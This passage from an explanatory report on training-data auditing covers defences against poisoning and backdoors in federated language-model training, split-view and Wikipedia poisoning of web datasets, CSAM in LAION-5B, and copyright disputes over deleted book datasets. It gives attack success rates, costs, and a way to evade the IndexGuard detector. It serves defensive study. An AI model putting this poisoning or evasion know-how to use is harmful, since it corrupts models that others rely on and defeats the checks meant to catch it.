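### Recognising a bad adapter update

*Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) is one such filter. It deals with clients that train on harmful answers and so weaken the shared model's refusals in general, without a trigger. Tao, Tian and colleagues used ten clients with 500 examples each and picked three at random in each of 100 rounds. When all ten clients were benign, 91% of a Llama model's answers to harmful requests passed a simple pattern-matching safety check, compared with 52% when three of the clients were malicious.

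The server examines how each client's adapter changed in the model's first layer. It scales the change to a standard length, so that only its direction matters, and calculates a score between 0 and 1:

$$s=\sigma(a^\top\tilde{x}+c)$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is the scaled change, $a$ and $c$ are numbers learned beforehand, and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The classifier flags a change as malicious if its score is 0.8 or more. In the best-performing version, the classifier scores each of a client's ten training steps in a round. If it flags a share $\rho$ of them, the server multiplies the client's weight by $(1-\rho)^7$.

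Under this penalty, a client with one flagged step keeps about 48% of its weight, and a client with five keeps less than 1%. An honest hospital with unusual data could therefore lose roughly half its influence if one of its steps is wrongly flagged in each round.

With three malicious clients, the defence raised the share of answers that passed the safety check to 92%, and it did about as well with five. The best of the seven existing defences in the comparison reached 62%. However, the comparison put the older methods at a disadvantage, because filters like Multi-Krum rely on malicious clients being a minority in each round. With three malicious clients in ten and three clients taking part in each round, malicious clients would be the majority in about 18% of rounds.

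The server has to see each client's adapter update, which secure aggregation would prevent. It also needs labelled examples of good and bad updates before training starts. Tao and colleagues produced these by simulating the same training setup with data from the same collections, so the examples closely resembled the updates the classifier later had to judge. The classifier may transfer poorly to a different base model, and it assumes that clients start from the same random adapter values used in its training.

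Updates also change as training goes on, which makes the classifier less accurate in later rounds. The best-performing version avoids this by having each client train a second adapter only for checking, which takes twice the graphics memory if both run at once. But a malicious client that controls its own software could presumably train the second adapter on harmless data and the real one on poisoned data.

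### Checking updates the server cannot read

IndexGuard is designed for systems with secure aggregation. Each client sends a list of the adapter parameters that changed most, but not the size or direction of the changes. The server compares the lists, excludes suspicious clients, and runs secure aggregation on the rest.

If each list contains $K$ parameters, and clients $i$ and $j$ send lists $S_i$ and $S_j$, their similarity is

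$$\text{IOS}_{ij}=\frac{|S_i\cap S_j|}{K}$$

Two lists of 1,000 parameters with 350 in common have a similarity of 0.35. Clients that train the same backdoor tend to change many of the same parameters. In one test with nine attackers among 30 clients, pairs of attackers had similarities of 0.28 to 0.41. Pairs of honest clients ranged from about 0.24 to 0.33, and mixed pairs from 0.20 to 0.29. Because these ranges overlap, a single pair's similarity is not enough to identify attackers. The server instead sorts the clients into groups and flags any group other than the largest whose members are unusually similar to one another.

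The three strict hospitals could also be at risk here, because their shared labelling rule might make their updates unusually alike. Dogani and colleagues include an optional setting that spares larger minority groups, which might protect the hospitals.

In the main tests, six of 30 clients were malicious and had poisoned 5% of their examples. On two standard text-classification datasets, IndexGuard classified 98% to 100% of clients correctly across four types of trigger. With more uneven data, detection accuracy for a rare-word trigger fell from 99.1% to 97.2%, or just under one mistake per 30 clients. Excluding a client also discards its clean data. With IndexGuard running, ordinary accuracy fell from 92.1% to 89.5% in one test and from 69.0% to 65.1% in another.

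These results depend on clients reporting their lists honestly. When malicious clients made their lists look more like those of honest clients, detection fell in the worst case almost to chance, scoring 0.55 where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. In that case, the backdoor still worked on 55% of triggered inputs after ten rounds without a defence. Dogani and colleagues suggest using cryptographic proofs that each list matches the client's real update.

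The lists may also leak information about the training text, as the pattern of changed parameters does in a keyboard model. IndexGuard examines a different part of the model, where parameters are less directly linked to particular words, and clients can disguise the parameter numbers so that the server learns only which entries match. The server still learns something about each client that secure aggregation alone would hide.

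| Defence | What the server must see | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Krum, trimmed mean | Every client's update | Most clients are sound, and honest updates are fairly similar |
| Clipping | Only that each update is within the limit | Few clients are bad, and none can claim extra weight |
| Testing the combined model | The model | The test includes inputs that reveal the fault |
| ProtegoFed | A summary of each client's main group of examples | All clients are honest and cooperate |
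| Safe-FedLLM | Every client's adapter update | Bad updates resemble the examples used to train the classifier |
| IndexGuard | A list of each client's most-changed parameters | Bad clients are a minority, act alike and report honestly |

### How realistic is the threat?

Shejwalkar and colleagues, who include two researchers at Google, argue that laboratory studies greatly exaggerate the danger to large systems. Those studies often assume that attackers control 20% to 50% of clients. On a keyboard app with a billion installations, controlling 25% of clients would mean controlling 250 million phones. Someone with that much access could make money more directly by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud.

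They consider it realistic for an attacker to poison the data on up to 0.1% of clients, or to tamper with the updates from up to 0.01%, a smaller share because tampering requires breaking into the device. For the keyboard, those shares still amount to a million phones and 100,000 phones. If 0.01% of phones were tampered with, only about one in ten rounds of 1,000 clients would include any of them.

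At these levels, plain averaging still worked, but it sometimes lost substantial accuracy. Tampering with 0.01% of clients reduced accuracy from 86.6% to 82.9% on one image dataset and from 85.4% to 76.4% on a dataset of purchases. The second drop is large for a system that the paper calls highly robust. With clipping or another simple defence, the loss was below one point in most settings, even with 1% of clients compromised. The sceptical case is therefore strong for attacks on general accuracy, provided the developer clips updates. *XFED* (2026) disputes the premise that so few clients would be compromised, arguing that malware or a compromised software update could reach a significant share of them.

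But Shejwalkar and colleagues did not test backdoors. Chen and colleagues tested them in 2026, using 100 clients with uneven data and unreliable connections. Between 1% and 10% of the clients were malicious, and there was no defence against poisoning. The server picked ten clients at random each round. They also found that earlier studies had exaggerated the risk, often by assuming that attackers take part in every round. An attacker would need to control about 70 of the 100 clients for random selection to include at least four malicious ones in 99% of rounds.

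Under these conditions, the six backdoor methods became much less reliable. On one dataset of hospital records, one method worked consistently and three others did poorly. On the purchase dataset, one method had a high success rate at one setting, but ordinary accuracy also collapsed, which a developer would notice. But several methods still worked well on image and text tasks. Chen and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but uneven. Their smallest attack used one client in 100, ten times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for poisoned data.

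An earlier test suggests that a tiny share of malicious clients can be enough to backdoor a text model. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) extended training to 200 rounds on a dataset of film reviews and found that a backdoor worked more than 90% of the time with 0.1% of clients malicious. On a dataset of news posts, 0.3% of clients over 100 rounds produced a reasonably effective backdoor. Attackers would have many rounds to work with if a keyboard model kept training on new data.

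Developers seem to doubt that poisoning can be detected, or at least act as if they do. Of the 14 federated-learning platforms and simulators that Chen and colleagues list, 11 offer no specific defence against poisoning. Most support differential privacy, which normally includes clipping, so they may have some protection not counted in the list.

Honest clients can also collect poisoned data by accident, which the argument about the difficulty of compromising clients does not cover. If an attacker plants examples in a popular public dataset, clients that use the dataset bring the poison into training themselves. The share of affected clients could then be far above 0.1% without the attacker breaking into any device.

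It also applies poorly to the ten hospitals, where each hospital is 10% of the clients and takes part in every round. With equal weights and the same clipping limit of 1, a single compromised hospital could shift each average by up to 0.1, ten times as far as the ten malicious clients in the earlier calculation. Shejwalkar and colleagues still consider such an attack unlikely because hospitals sign contracts, employ professionals to maintain their software, and would risk legal action. The pneumonia company would rely on those safeguards more than on anything it could detect in the updates.

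## What is lost when only temporary copies or links are used?

Unlike the pneumonia company, a developer that trains on web pages handles every page on its own computers. Its ability to check those pages a year later depends on how much of each one it kept.

A fetch-and-discard pipeline downloads a page, extracts the text, turns it into tokens, trains on them and deletes everything except perhaps a log entry. A link-only dataset is a list of web addresses, usually with captions or labels, and everyone who trains on it has to download the contents again. The best-known example is LAION-5B, a collection of 5.85 billion image links with captions. The image generator Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of it. LAION, the German non-profit that released the dataset in 2022, also discarded the images it had downloaded while building it.

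### The copyright argument for each design

To build LAION-5B, LAION took image addresses and captions from Common Crawl and downloaded the images. It then removed pairs whose image and caption matched poorly, using CLIP, a model that converts images and text into comparable lists of numbers called embeddings. According to LAION's *Questions, answered*, the organisation afterwards "discarded all the photos", and its datasets are "simply indexes to the internet". LAION therefore does not publish copies of the pictures, but its downloads were copies, and for those it relies on the EU exception for text and data mining by research organisations.

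The photographer Robert Kneschke sued over one of these downloads. In 2024 a Hamburg court found for LAION under the research exception, but it refused to treat the download as a temporary copy. Hembt, Lutzhöft and Bond, in *Long-awaited German judgment by the District Court of Hamburg (Kneschke v. LAION)*, explain the reasoning: the deletion happened because LAION had deliberately programmed it, not as an independent result of the technical process. This is a hard test for any fetch-and-discard pipeline to pass, since somebody always has to program the deletion. (The two sides even disagreed about whether LAION had deleted Kneschke's photo.)

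The Higher Regional Court in Hamburg upheld the result in December 2025 and held that LAION could also rely on the general data mining exception, according to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)*. The case is pending at Germany's Federal Court of Justice. Both exceptions let developers keep copies for a time, so discarding the photos may have added little to LAION's legal defence.

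In *RefinedGAW*, Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026) argue more cautiously for links. They processed 122 million documents from German university websites but published only an index of addresses, descriptions and fingerprints. They say EU law is less settled on keeping and sharing a collection of works than on mining it, and they cite LAION-5B as a precedent. They also cite *Copyright challenges in open-source AI development in the European Union* (Drabczyk and Tarkowski, 2026) as evidence that the same uncertainty has stopped other European groups from releasing collections they had already built. Idahl and colleagues still have the full text and may let named researchers use it to repeat a study, so a link-only release doesn't always mean the originals are gone.

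Besides copyright, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) mentions privacy and the cost of storage as reasons to publish links. For LAION-5B, storage would mean keeping several hundred terabytes of images. But copyright does seem to matter. The maintainers of the dataset described in *Public Domain 12M* (Meyer, Padgett and colleagues, 2024) store its 12.4 million images themselves, to protect against dead links and changed content. They say they can do this because the images are in the public domain.

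### One page, a year later

Suppose a gardening site says on one page that foxglove leaves make a soothing tea. Foxglove is poisonous, and the writer meant comfrey. A developer downloads the page in March and trains a model on it. In April the writer corrects the mistake. The following March, users report that the model recommends foxglove tea.

The developer might have kept the full text, the token sequence, a manifest with a fingerprint of the file, or just the link. (The first two columns assume that it kept the address as well.)

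| Question | Full text | Token sequence | Manifest with fingerprint | Link alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did the page say? | Yes | Yes, except for anything that cleaning removed | No | Only what it says now |
| Does any training page recommend foxglove tea? | Yes, by searching | Yes, after decoding | No | Only if the page still says so |
| Has the page changed since training? | Yes, and how | Yes, and how | Yes, but not how | No |
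| Did the model train on this archived copy? | Yes | Usually | Yes, if the file is identical | No |
| How much did the page influence the answer? | An estimate | An estimate | No | No |

Tokenisation is reversible, so the tokens are nearly as useful as the text, and a developer that deletes the page but keeps its tokens has probably kept a copy of the work.

A fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, is much less useful. A common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any length into a 256-bit number. The same file always gives the same number, changing one letter gives an unrelated one, and there is no practical way to recover the file from the number. If the developer finds the March version of the gardening page in a public web archive and its fingerprint matches the one in the manifest, the page was almost certainly in the training data. If the fingerprint doesn't match, the developer learns very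 little, because the archive may have saved the same page with a different advertisement.

Fingerprints can also confirm a guess. An engineer who suspects that the writer changed only one word could replace "comfrey" on today's page with each of 100,000 dictionary words and fingerprint every version, which takes a computer seconds. The version with "foxglove" would match. With ten unknown words, there would be $10^{50}$ versions, too many to try. The engineer would also first need a reason to suspect this page out of billions. The manifest can't provide one, because two pages that both recommend foxglove tea have fingerprints no more alike than those of any other two pages.

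A developer would do better to fingerprint both the original file and the text it trained on. Idahl and colleagues fingerprinted the extracted text. When they downloaded PDFs again, 56% of the files they could still get were identical to the originals, but only 36% of those identical files produced the stored text, because the software that reads scanned pages doesn't always give the same result.

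### How quickly links stop working

On 3 August 2026, Idahl and colleagues tried to download a sample of 10,000 web pages and 10,000 PDFs from their index, which goes back to 2012. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues had done something similar with CC3M, a dataset of 3.3 million image links, using original files saved in 2018.

| Links | Tested | Still downloadable | Identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| University web pages from June 2025 (Idahl and colleagues) | August 2026 | 75% | Not reported |
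| University PDFs from June 2025 (Idahl and colleagues) | August 2026 | 83% | Not reported |
| University web pages from 2012 to 2025 (Idahl and colleagues) | August 2026 | 36% | 5% (extracted text) |
| University PDFs from 2012 to 2025 (Idahl and colleagues) | August 2026 | 40% | 23% (file) |
| CC3M images (Carlini and colleagues) | 2023 | 88% | 33% (file) |

About a quarter of the university web pages were inaccessible after 14 months. Some of them still exist, but their sites now disallow automated access. Download rates also understate the loss, because most of the older pages that still load have changed. The gardening page would count as a successful download even though the sentence about foxglove is gone.

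Because links die, two teams can also use the "same" dataset but train on different data. *Theia* (2026) describes rebuilding part of Incidents1M, an image dataset distributed as links because of copyright and the cost of bandwidth. Whenever a download failed permanently, the software replaced it with another link from the remaining 1.7 million. This is a sensible way to get enough images, but another team running the same software a year later would get a different selection.

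Link-only data also make it harder to find out whether a model trained on a particular image. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) tested methods for this on Stable Diffusion, and the researchers needed images known to have been in the training set. About 10% of the LAION links they tried were dead. They couldn't be certain about the rest, since someone might have replaced an image after Stable Diffusion's developers downloaded it.

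### Poisoning by changing the page

Someone might also replace an image deliberately. The addresses in a link-only dataset stay fixed, but domain registrations expire, and anyone can then buy the domain and put a different image at the old address. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because later users download something different from what the dataset's maker saw. The attacker can't edit the captions but can choose domains that hosted images with captions that suit the attack.

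At 2023 prices, an attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M, an earlier LAION dataset, for no more than $60 a year. That is about 40,000 images, far more than they would need. Researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of the dataset and trained a model on it. In 60% of their attempts, the model put a particular picture in the category they had chosen. In a second test, they got a safety filter to flag a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

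People were still downloading these datasets. The team bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets, logged the requests, and returned an error message instead of an image. Over six months, it counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that somebody had already poisoned LAION-400M, and found none. Their search was limited, however, because nobody had saved the original images. They had to compare embeddings instead, and by August 2022 about 183 million images, or 45% of the dataset, had changed at least slightly. Many of these changes were probably harmless, such as resizing. The team checked a few thousand of the affected domains. Comparing embeddings would also miss a poisoned image designed to have an embedding close to the original's.

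After the researchers contacted them, the maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B, added SHA-256 fingerprints of their images. The most popular download tool can now reject any file that doesn't match. Rejecting these files stops the attack but also throws away a lot of good data. In CC3M, it would remove 1.8 million of the 2.9 million images still online. LAION also calculated LAION-5B's fingerprints in early 2023, after it had collected and filtered the links, so if someone swapped an image before then, the replacement has a valid fingerprint.

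When a developer downloads web pages and then discards them, an auditor may be unable to find a malicious edit that was online only briefly. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of the articles in an official snapshot of English Wikipedia by timing them so that each article was copied before volunteers reversed the edit, though they think blocks on suspicious accounts would keep the real number much lower. The snapshot preserves the bad edits, so an auditor can find them later. If a developer instead downloaded the live article before the edit was reversed and then discarded it, an auditor who followed the link would find a clean article. Wikipedia's public edit history might still reveal the attack, but most websites don't have one.

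### Illegal images in LAION-5B

In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to child sexual abuse material. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes a search that compared image fingerprints with databases of known material, used classifiers, and looked for similar images. It found many hundreds of known images, along with new candidates that outside organisations later verified. Fingerprint matching alone could not have found the new ones because they were not yet in the databases.

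404 Media reported 3,226 suspected items of child abuse material in LAION's dataset, of which outside organisations had validated 1,008. LAION withdrew the dataset, but other people already had the list of links, and some had downloaded the images. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* notes that open datasets are hard to clean up when no central organisation hosts the data.

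LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion links in August 2024. LAION (2024) explains that child-protection organisations supplied 16.2 million fingerprints of known material. LAION compared these with the image fingerprints it had calculated to defend against poisoning, and removed 2,236 links without anyone having to open them. It estimates that about 1,228 of the removed links were already dead.

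LAION describes 2,236 as an upper limit on links to material known to its partners. The figure doesn't include illegal images that nobody has listed. Exact fingerprints also miss a known image if someone has resized it and the new version isn't on a list. If an image disappeared before early 2023, LAION had no file to fingerprint. LAION tried to catch unlisted material by removing about 65 million more links whose images had a very high "unsafe" score and whose text contained suspicious keywords.

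Cleaning the list did not change the models already trained on it. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Thiel praised the new version but wanted developers to withdraw "tainted models". The company Runway had just removed an older version of Stable Diffusion. Investigators would need the developer's own files, or fingerprints of them, to establish whether a model had trained on a particular illegal image, because a link that worked in December 2023 doesn't prove what the developer downloaded a year or more earlier.

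### Why a training log can't replace the data

A developer that has discarded its data may still have a log of which documents the model trained on at each step, and the random seed, a starting number that makes the software repeat the same "random" choices. If it still had the documents, it could use these records to repeat the training run almost exactly, with only small rounding differences between machines.

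In its simplest form, one step of training changes the parameters like this:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla L(z_{i_t},\theta_t)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $i_t$ is the index of the document used at step $t$. The seed gives the starting parameters and the log gives $i_t$, but nobody can calculate the gradient without the document $z_{i_t}$ itself.

The earlier model has one parameter and the loss $\tfrac12(\theta-z)^2$. The parameter starts at 0, and the model trains once on the examples 1, 2 and 9, in that order, with a step size of 0.5. The parameter moves to 0.5, then 1.25, then 5.125. If each number came from a web page and the page with the 2 has since disappeared, a rerun that skips it ends at 4.75. If the page still exists but now contains 4, the rerun ends at 5.625. The log is correct in every case, since it records only that the model trained on pages one, two and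 three.

If the developer had saved the parameter just before and just after the second step, it could work out that the missing number was 2. This isn't practical for a large language model, because checkpoints are usually hundreds or thousands of steps apart and each step combines many documents.

The developer could instead retrain on the pages that survive. If the new model also recommends foxglove tea, the missing pages weren't necessary for the fault. If it doesn't, the cause could be any of the missing or changed pages, or the way their absence altered the rest of training. Idahl and colleagues point out that recent pages and long-lasting addresses are overrepresented among the surviving pages.

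### Why a developer might still discard the data

The abuse material in LAION-5B is also a strong argument against keeping everything. According to the Stanford report, as quoted by 404 Media, anyone who had downloaded the images, even in late 2023, possessed thousands of illegal ones. A developer that has deleted its files also can't leak them, and its staff can't reuse them for unapproved purposes.

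Old copies can also keep material available after people have taken it down. Idahl and colleagues warn that saved university pages may contain names and contact details that have since disappeared from the live site. Their download tool fetches only what is public now and follows each site's current rules for automated visitors, including rules added since the crawls began in 2012. If someone removes a personal page, later users of the dataset won't get it. This leaves a gap in an auditor's evidence, but the person who removed the page would probably think the system had worked properly.

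This argument is stronger for fetch-and-discard pipelines than for link-only datasets. Each user of a link-only dataset makes a new copy and can keep it indefinitely. LAION accepts requests to remove personal data from its lists but says it can't do anything about older versions that other people are sharing. Meyer and colleagues add that repeated downloads push costs onto the websites, many of which belong to museums and other public institutions.

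It is unclear how many large developers used fetch-and-discard pipelines in 2025 and 2026, because most don't disclose how long they keep their training text. LAION's pipeline is well documented, but it discarded images after filtering, not after training a model on them. Discarding each document immediately after use would be awkward when training a large language model. Removing near-duplicates requires comparing documents across the whole collection, and a developer that repeats its best documents, as the Allen Institute did for Olmo 3, would have to download them again each time. Keeping the text for weeks or months before deleting it would be much easier. Some large developers keep at least part of their data for longer. OpenAI still had fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 when it searched for mentions of goblins, and Anthropic kept a library of books that later became the subject of a court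 ruling.

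## What happens when datasets are deleted over copyright?

Anthropic originally saw no reason to delete any of the books it collected. One of its founders downloaded Books3, a set of 196,640 pirated books, in early 2021. That June the company took at least five million copies from Library Genesis (LibGen), a pirate site, and in July 2022 it took at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). In 2024 it turned to printed books, buying millions, often second-hand, and paying contractors to cut off the bindings, scan the pages and discard the paper. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) describes how these files went into a central library, from which engineers chose different sets of books to train different models. Anthropic planned to "store everything forever", and it kept books even after deciding never to train on them.

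Three authors filed *Bartz v. Anthropic* in August 2024, and the case ended with a $1.5 billion settlement that required Anthropic to destroy the LibGen and PiLiMi files. OpenAI had deleted two datasets of pirated books in 2022, about a year before the first lawsuit against it over books, and the parties to that lawsuit are still arguing about the deletion.

### Liability for keeping the books

Judge William Alsup ruled on fair use in *Bartz* on 23 June 2025. Anthropic argued that it had copied the books for a single purpose, which was training. Alsup disagreed and considered each use separately:

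| Copies | Fair use? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Copies used for training | Yes | Training put the books to a very different use, and the authors did not allege that Claude gave users infringing copies |
| Scans of purchased books | Yes | Each scan replaced a paper copy that Anthropic owned, and it stayed inside the company |
| The pirated library | No | Anthropic took books it could have bought and kept them for whatever use might come up |

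A court can therefore rule that training was lawful and still hold the developer liable for what it stores. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, so the maximum for the 482,460 works the settlement eventually covered was about $72 billion. At the usual minimum of $750 per work, the total would have been about $362 million.

Deleting the files sooner would probably not have spared Anthropic from liability. Judge Alsup wrote that pirating a book one could have bought is "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even if the developer trains on it and discards it immediately, though the case did not depend on that rule. Statutory damages are also counted by work, so the five pirated copies of Graeber's *The Good Nurse* in the library would count once, however long Anthropic kept them. For a developer that already holds pirated files, deletion removes a separate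 ground of liability, but the developer could still be liable for the download.

Developers have much less incentive to delete books they have bought. Alsup held that Anthropic could keep its scans for all the ordinary uses of a library book. If a model repeats something strange from one of those books, an engineer can presumably open the scan and read it.

It is less clear whether engineers may make further copies for an audit. Alsup declined to approve copies that engineers had made from the library for purposes other than training, because Anthropic had provided too little evidence about those copies. In a footnote, he mentions plagiarism checking as a use that, unlike training, needs a permanent copy. A developer could argue that auditing resembles plagiarism checking, but Alsup does not consider this argument. The ruling also does not cover web pages and other texts that Anthropic could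 not have bought.

Other courts do not have to follow the ruling, and the parties settled before any appeals court reviewed it. Two days after the ruling, the judge in a case against Meta took a more lenient view of downloads from LibGen. In a letter to the court in its own case, OpenAI (2025) quotes that judge as holding that the downloading was transformative because Meta's ultimate use of the books was transformative.

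### What Anthropic has to destroy

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, approved the settlement and entered final judgment on 20 July 2026. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) requires Anthropic to destroy the original LibGen and PiLiMi files, and every copy derived from them, within 30 days of final judgment, and then to certify the deletion in writing to the authors' lawyers. The 30 days run even if there is an appeal, so the deadline was 19 August 2026. The agreement and the judgment both predate that deadline, so they cannot confirm that the files were destroyed.

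The agreement expressly lets Anthropic keep its scans and any copies made from them. It also exempts from deletion any files that Anthropic has a legal duty to preserve. The owners of 1,802 works opted out in time and can still sue, in which case Anthropic may have to keep the files relevant to their claims. Its lawyers could then hold a sealed set that its engineers are not allowed to open.

The settlement covers only books from LibGen and PiLiMi, so its destruction clause does not apply to Books3. Any duty to delete Books3 would have to come from outside the settlement.

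Destroying every derived copy may be difficult. Anthropic copied each selected book into a training set, cleaned it, tokenised it and copied the tokens repeatedly during training. It told the court that even estimating the number of copies would be impractical. On a plain reading, the clause covers the cleaned and tokenised versions too. A developer that had logged each processing step would find it much easier to locate every copy and certify honestly that all of them were gone.

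Anthropic's settlement requires it to delete data but not models. One author asked for the models to be deleted, but Judge Martínez-Olguín held that the request went beyond the settlement (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). The FTC's orders against Everalbum and WW required the companies to delete models as well as data.

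### What did Anthropic say about its commercial models?

The effect on inspection may be small, because Anthropic says that its commercial models never used these files. *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), a summary by Lieff Cabraser, one of the authors' law firms, describes Anthropic as "certifying" this. Caitlin Andrews describes the statement in the same way in *What the proposed Anthropic copyright settlement could mean for AI data deletion*, written for an association of privacy professionals.

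In the agreement, Anthropic "represents" that no part of either dataset was in the training corpus of any language model it had released commercially. A representation is a formal statement of fact by one party to the other. Anthropic has to certify only the deletion. Martínez-Olguín quoted the representation when approving the settlement but did not separately find that it was true.

The wording doesn't cover Books3 or any model that Anthropic never released commercially. Alsup's ruling refers to models trained on at least two selections from LibGen and four from PiLiMi. The wording and the ruling can both be correct if those models stayed inside the company. Losing the files would then mainly affect internal research. For example, Anthropic had trained models on different selections of books to compare the results, and engineers could no longer repeat those experiments with the same files.

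Outsiders would struggle to check the representation by questioning Claude. If it recited a page of Johnson's *The Feather Thief*, the text could have come from the scan of a purchased copy, since the scanned library contained all nine books in the case. Records of what went into each model would be better evidence. Anthropic gave the authors' lawyers a spreadsheet showing the composition of various training mixes but took it back in April 2025, and the two sides were still arguing over it when Alsup ruled.

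### Why did OpenAI delete Books1 and Books2?

In 2018, an OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books from LibGen. The company turned them into two datasets, Books1 and Books2, and used them to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. It stopped using the datasets in late 2021 and deleted them in mid-2022. According to OpenAI, this was before it had decided to launch ChatGPT, so the data were gone from its working systems before the public could report that product's faults. In its letter, OpenAI does not mention any fault that it was unable to trace because of the deletion.

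OpenAI's explanation of the deletion has changed several times:

- In March 2024, its lawyers wrote that it had deleted the datasets "due to their non-use".
- In January 2025, its witness testified that lawyers had been involved in the decision. OpenAI's counsel then blocked further questions, citing attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential.
- In June 2025, it withdrew the letters that gave non-use as the reason and replaced them with versions that did not.
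- In July 2025, it told the authors that it did not believe there were any reasons it could disclose without revealing legal advice.

OpenAI maintains that it has been consistent. It says that it was never confidential that nobody was using the datasets, but that its reasons for deleting them were "based on legal advice". This is unusually direct evidence that legal considerations played a part in a deletion, but it is unclear which ones. The lawyers may have been worried about copyright or applying a general policy on old data.

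The authors suing OpenAI wanted to read the lawyers' messages because the messages might show that the company knew it was infringing. On 24 November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ruled that OpenAI had given up its right to keep them secret. Wang had read a sample and considered such messages "likely probative of willfulness", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025).

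District Judge Sidney Stein (2026), in *Opinion & Order*, reversed this on 6 February. Stein held that the phrase "due to non-use" revealed no legal advice, so using it could not waive the privilege. OpenAI had expressed itself badly, but it had always claimed privilege over its lawyers' advice. It denied infringing wilfully but had not argued in its defence that it believed its conduct was lawful, which would have made the advice relevant. At a January hearing, Stein had said of the company's shifting stance that "it's not a good look", as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026) reported.

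The February ruling does not settle why OpenAI deleted the datasets. Stein did agree with Wang that the authors had not provided enough facts to support their claim that OpenAI unlawfully destroyed evidence by deleting them.

In 2024, OpenAI told the authors that it was still looking for copies of the two deleted datasets. It later recovered versions of both, which had survived outside the systems it was using, and gave them to the authors. The authors argue that these versions are incomplete. OpenAI replies that they contain everything it used for GPT-3, and that GPT-3.5 used only a subset of the same data. OpenAI has also handed over the raw files that one employee downloaded. A second employee's files are missing, and OpenAI believes that it either never kept them or failed to move them to a new storage system.

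### Damned either way?

ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website that follows AI copyright cases, described the position after Wang's ruling as "Damned if you do, damned if you don't." Alsup had faulted Anthropic for keeping its pirated books, and now OpenAI's reasons for deleting its own could become evidence against it. OpenAI likewise accused the authors' lawyers of attacking Anthropic for "hoarding" unused books while treating OpenAI's removal of unused books as suspicious.

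This dilemma mostly affects companies with pirated files. Under Alsup's ruling, a company that bought its books has little reason to delete them, and it would have less to explain if it did. Stein's ruling has also made deletion less risky, because the authors who are suing cannot read the legal advice behind the deletion.

The timing of deletion may be a more serious problem. A company that wants to delete its data has a reason to do so early, before a foreseeable lawsuit obliges it to keep the data, but that is when it knows least about how the model will behave. OpenAI's deletion fits this pattern, though this doesn't show that OpenAI timed it to avoid having to keep the data.

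### The dispute over OpenAI's search tools

The New York Times, the Daily News and other news organisations are also suing OpenAI. On 9 July 2026, they asked the court to punish it for allegedly withholding and destroying evidence. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* summarises the allegations that OpenAI deleted logs of ChatGPT conversations and, for two years, concealed tools that could search its training data and ChatGPT's answers for the publishers' articles.

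The publishers say they learned of the tools when they questioned Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI witness, for a second time, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026). The New York Times (2026), a party to the case, reports that much of this testimony is redacted in the public version and that the publishers want fines and other penalties. OpenAI has said it limits the sharing of ChatGPT logs to protect users' privacy, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*.

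These are one side's allegations. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported in March that Wang had postponed a decision on an earlier request for sanctions while ordering OpenAI to hand over 88 million ChatGPT logs. The logs predate a filter OpenAI introduced to stop the model from reproducing protected books and articles.

The two allegations concern different kinds of inspection. Deleting chat logs makes it harder to find out how often a model repeated an article to its users, but does not affect a search of the training data. If the publishers are right about the tools, OpenAI could trace the sources of its training data better than it admitted. The goblin investigation does not settle whether they are right, because OpenAI searched fine-tuning data for a few words, which is much easier than searching all of its training data and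 users' conversations for a newspaper's articles.

The dispute could also discourage developers from building such tools. A company that can search its training data for its own audits may have to run searches for the people suing it, because it would have a harder time arguing that their requests are too burdensome.

### What could engineers still inspect?

The table compares what may remain of Anthropic's LibGen and PiLiMi files with what remains of OpenAI's Books1 and Books2.

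| What may remain | Anthropic | OpenAI | What engineers could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | Destruction due by 19 August 2026, unless a preservation duty applies | Recovered versions of both datasets; the parties dispute whether they are complete | Audit the text, search it for poison, trace sources and estimate influence |
| Token files | Covered by the same duty | Not mentioned in Stein's ruling or OpenAI's letter | Nearly everything the text allows, after decoding |
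| Other copies of the same books | Scans of purchased books | One employee's raw download | Read what a book says, though the training copy may have differed |
| Catalogues and source lists | Not mentioned in the destruction clause | Testimony about who downloaded the books and when | Find out where a book came from, without reading it |
| Records of training mixes | A spreadsheet existed in 2025 | Testimony that GPT-3.5 used a subset of the data | Find out which collections a model trained on |
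| Model weights | No duty to delete them | Unclear for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | Test behaviour and check whether the model can recite a passage |

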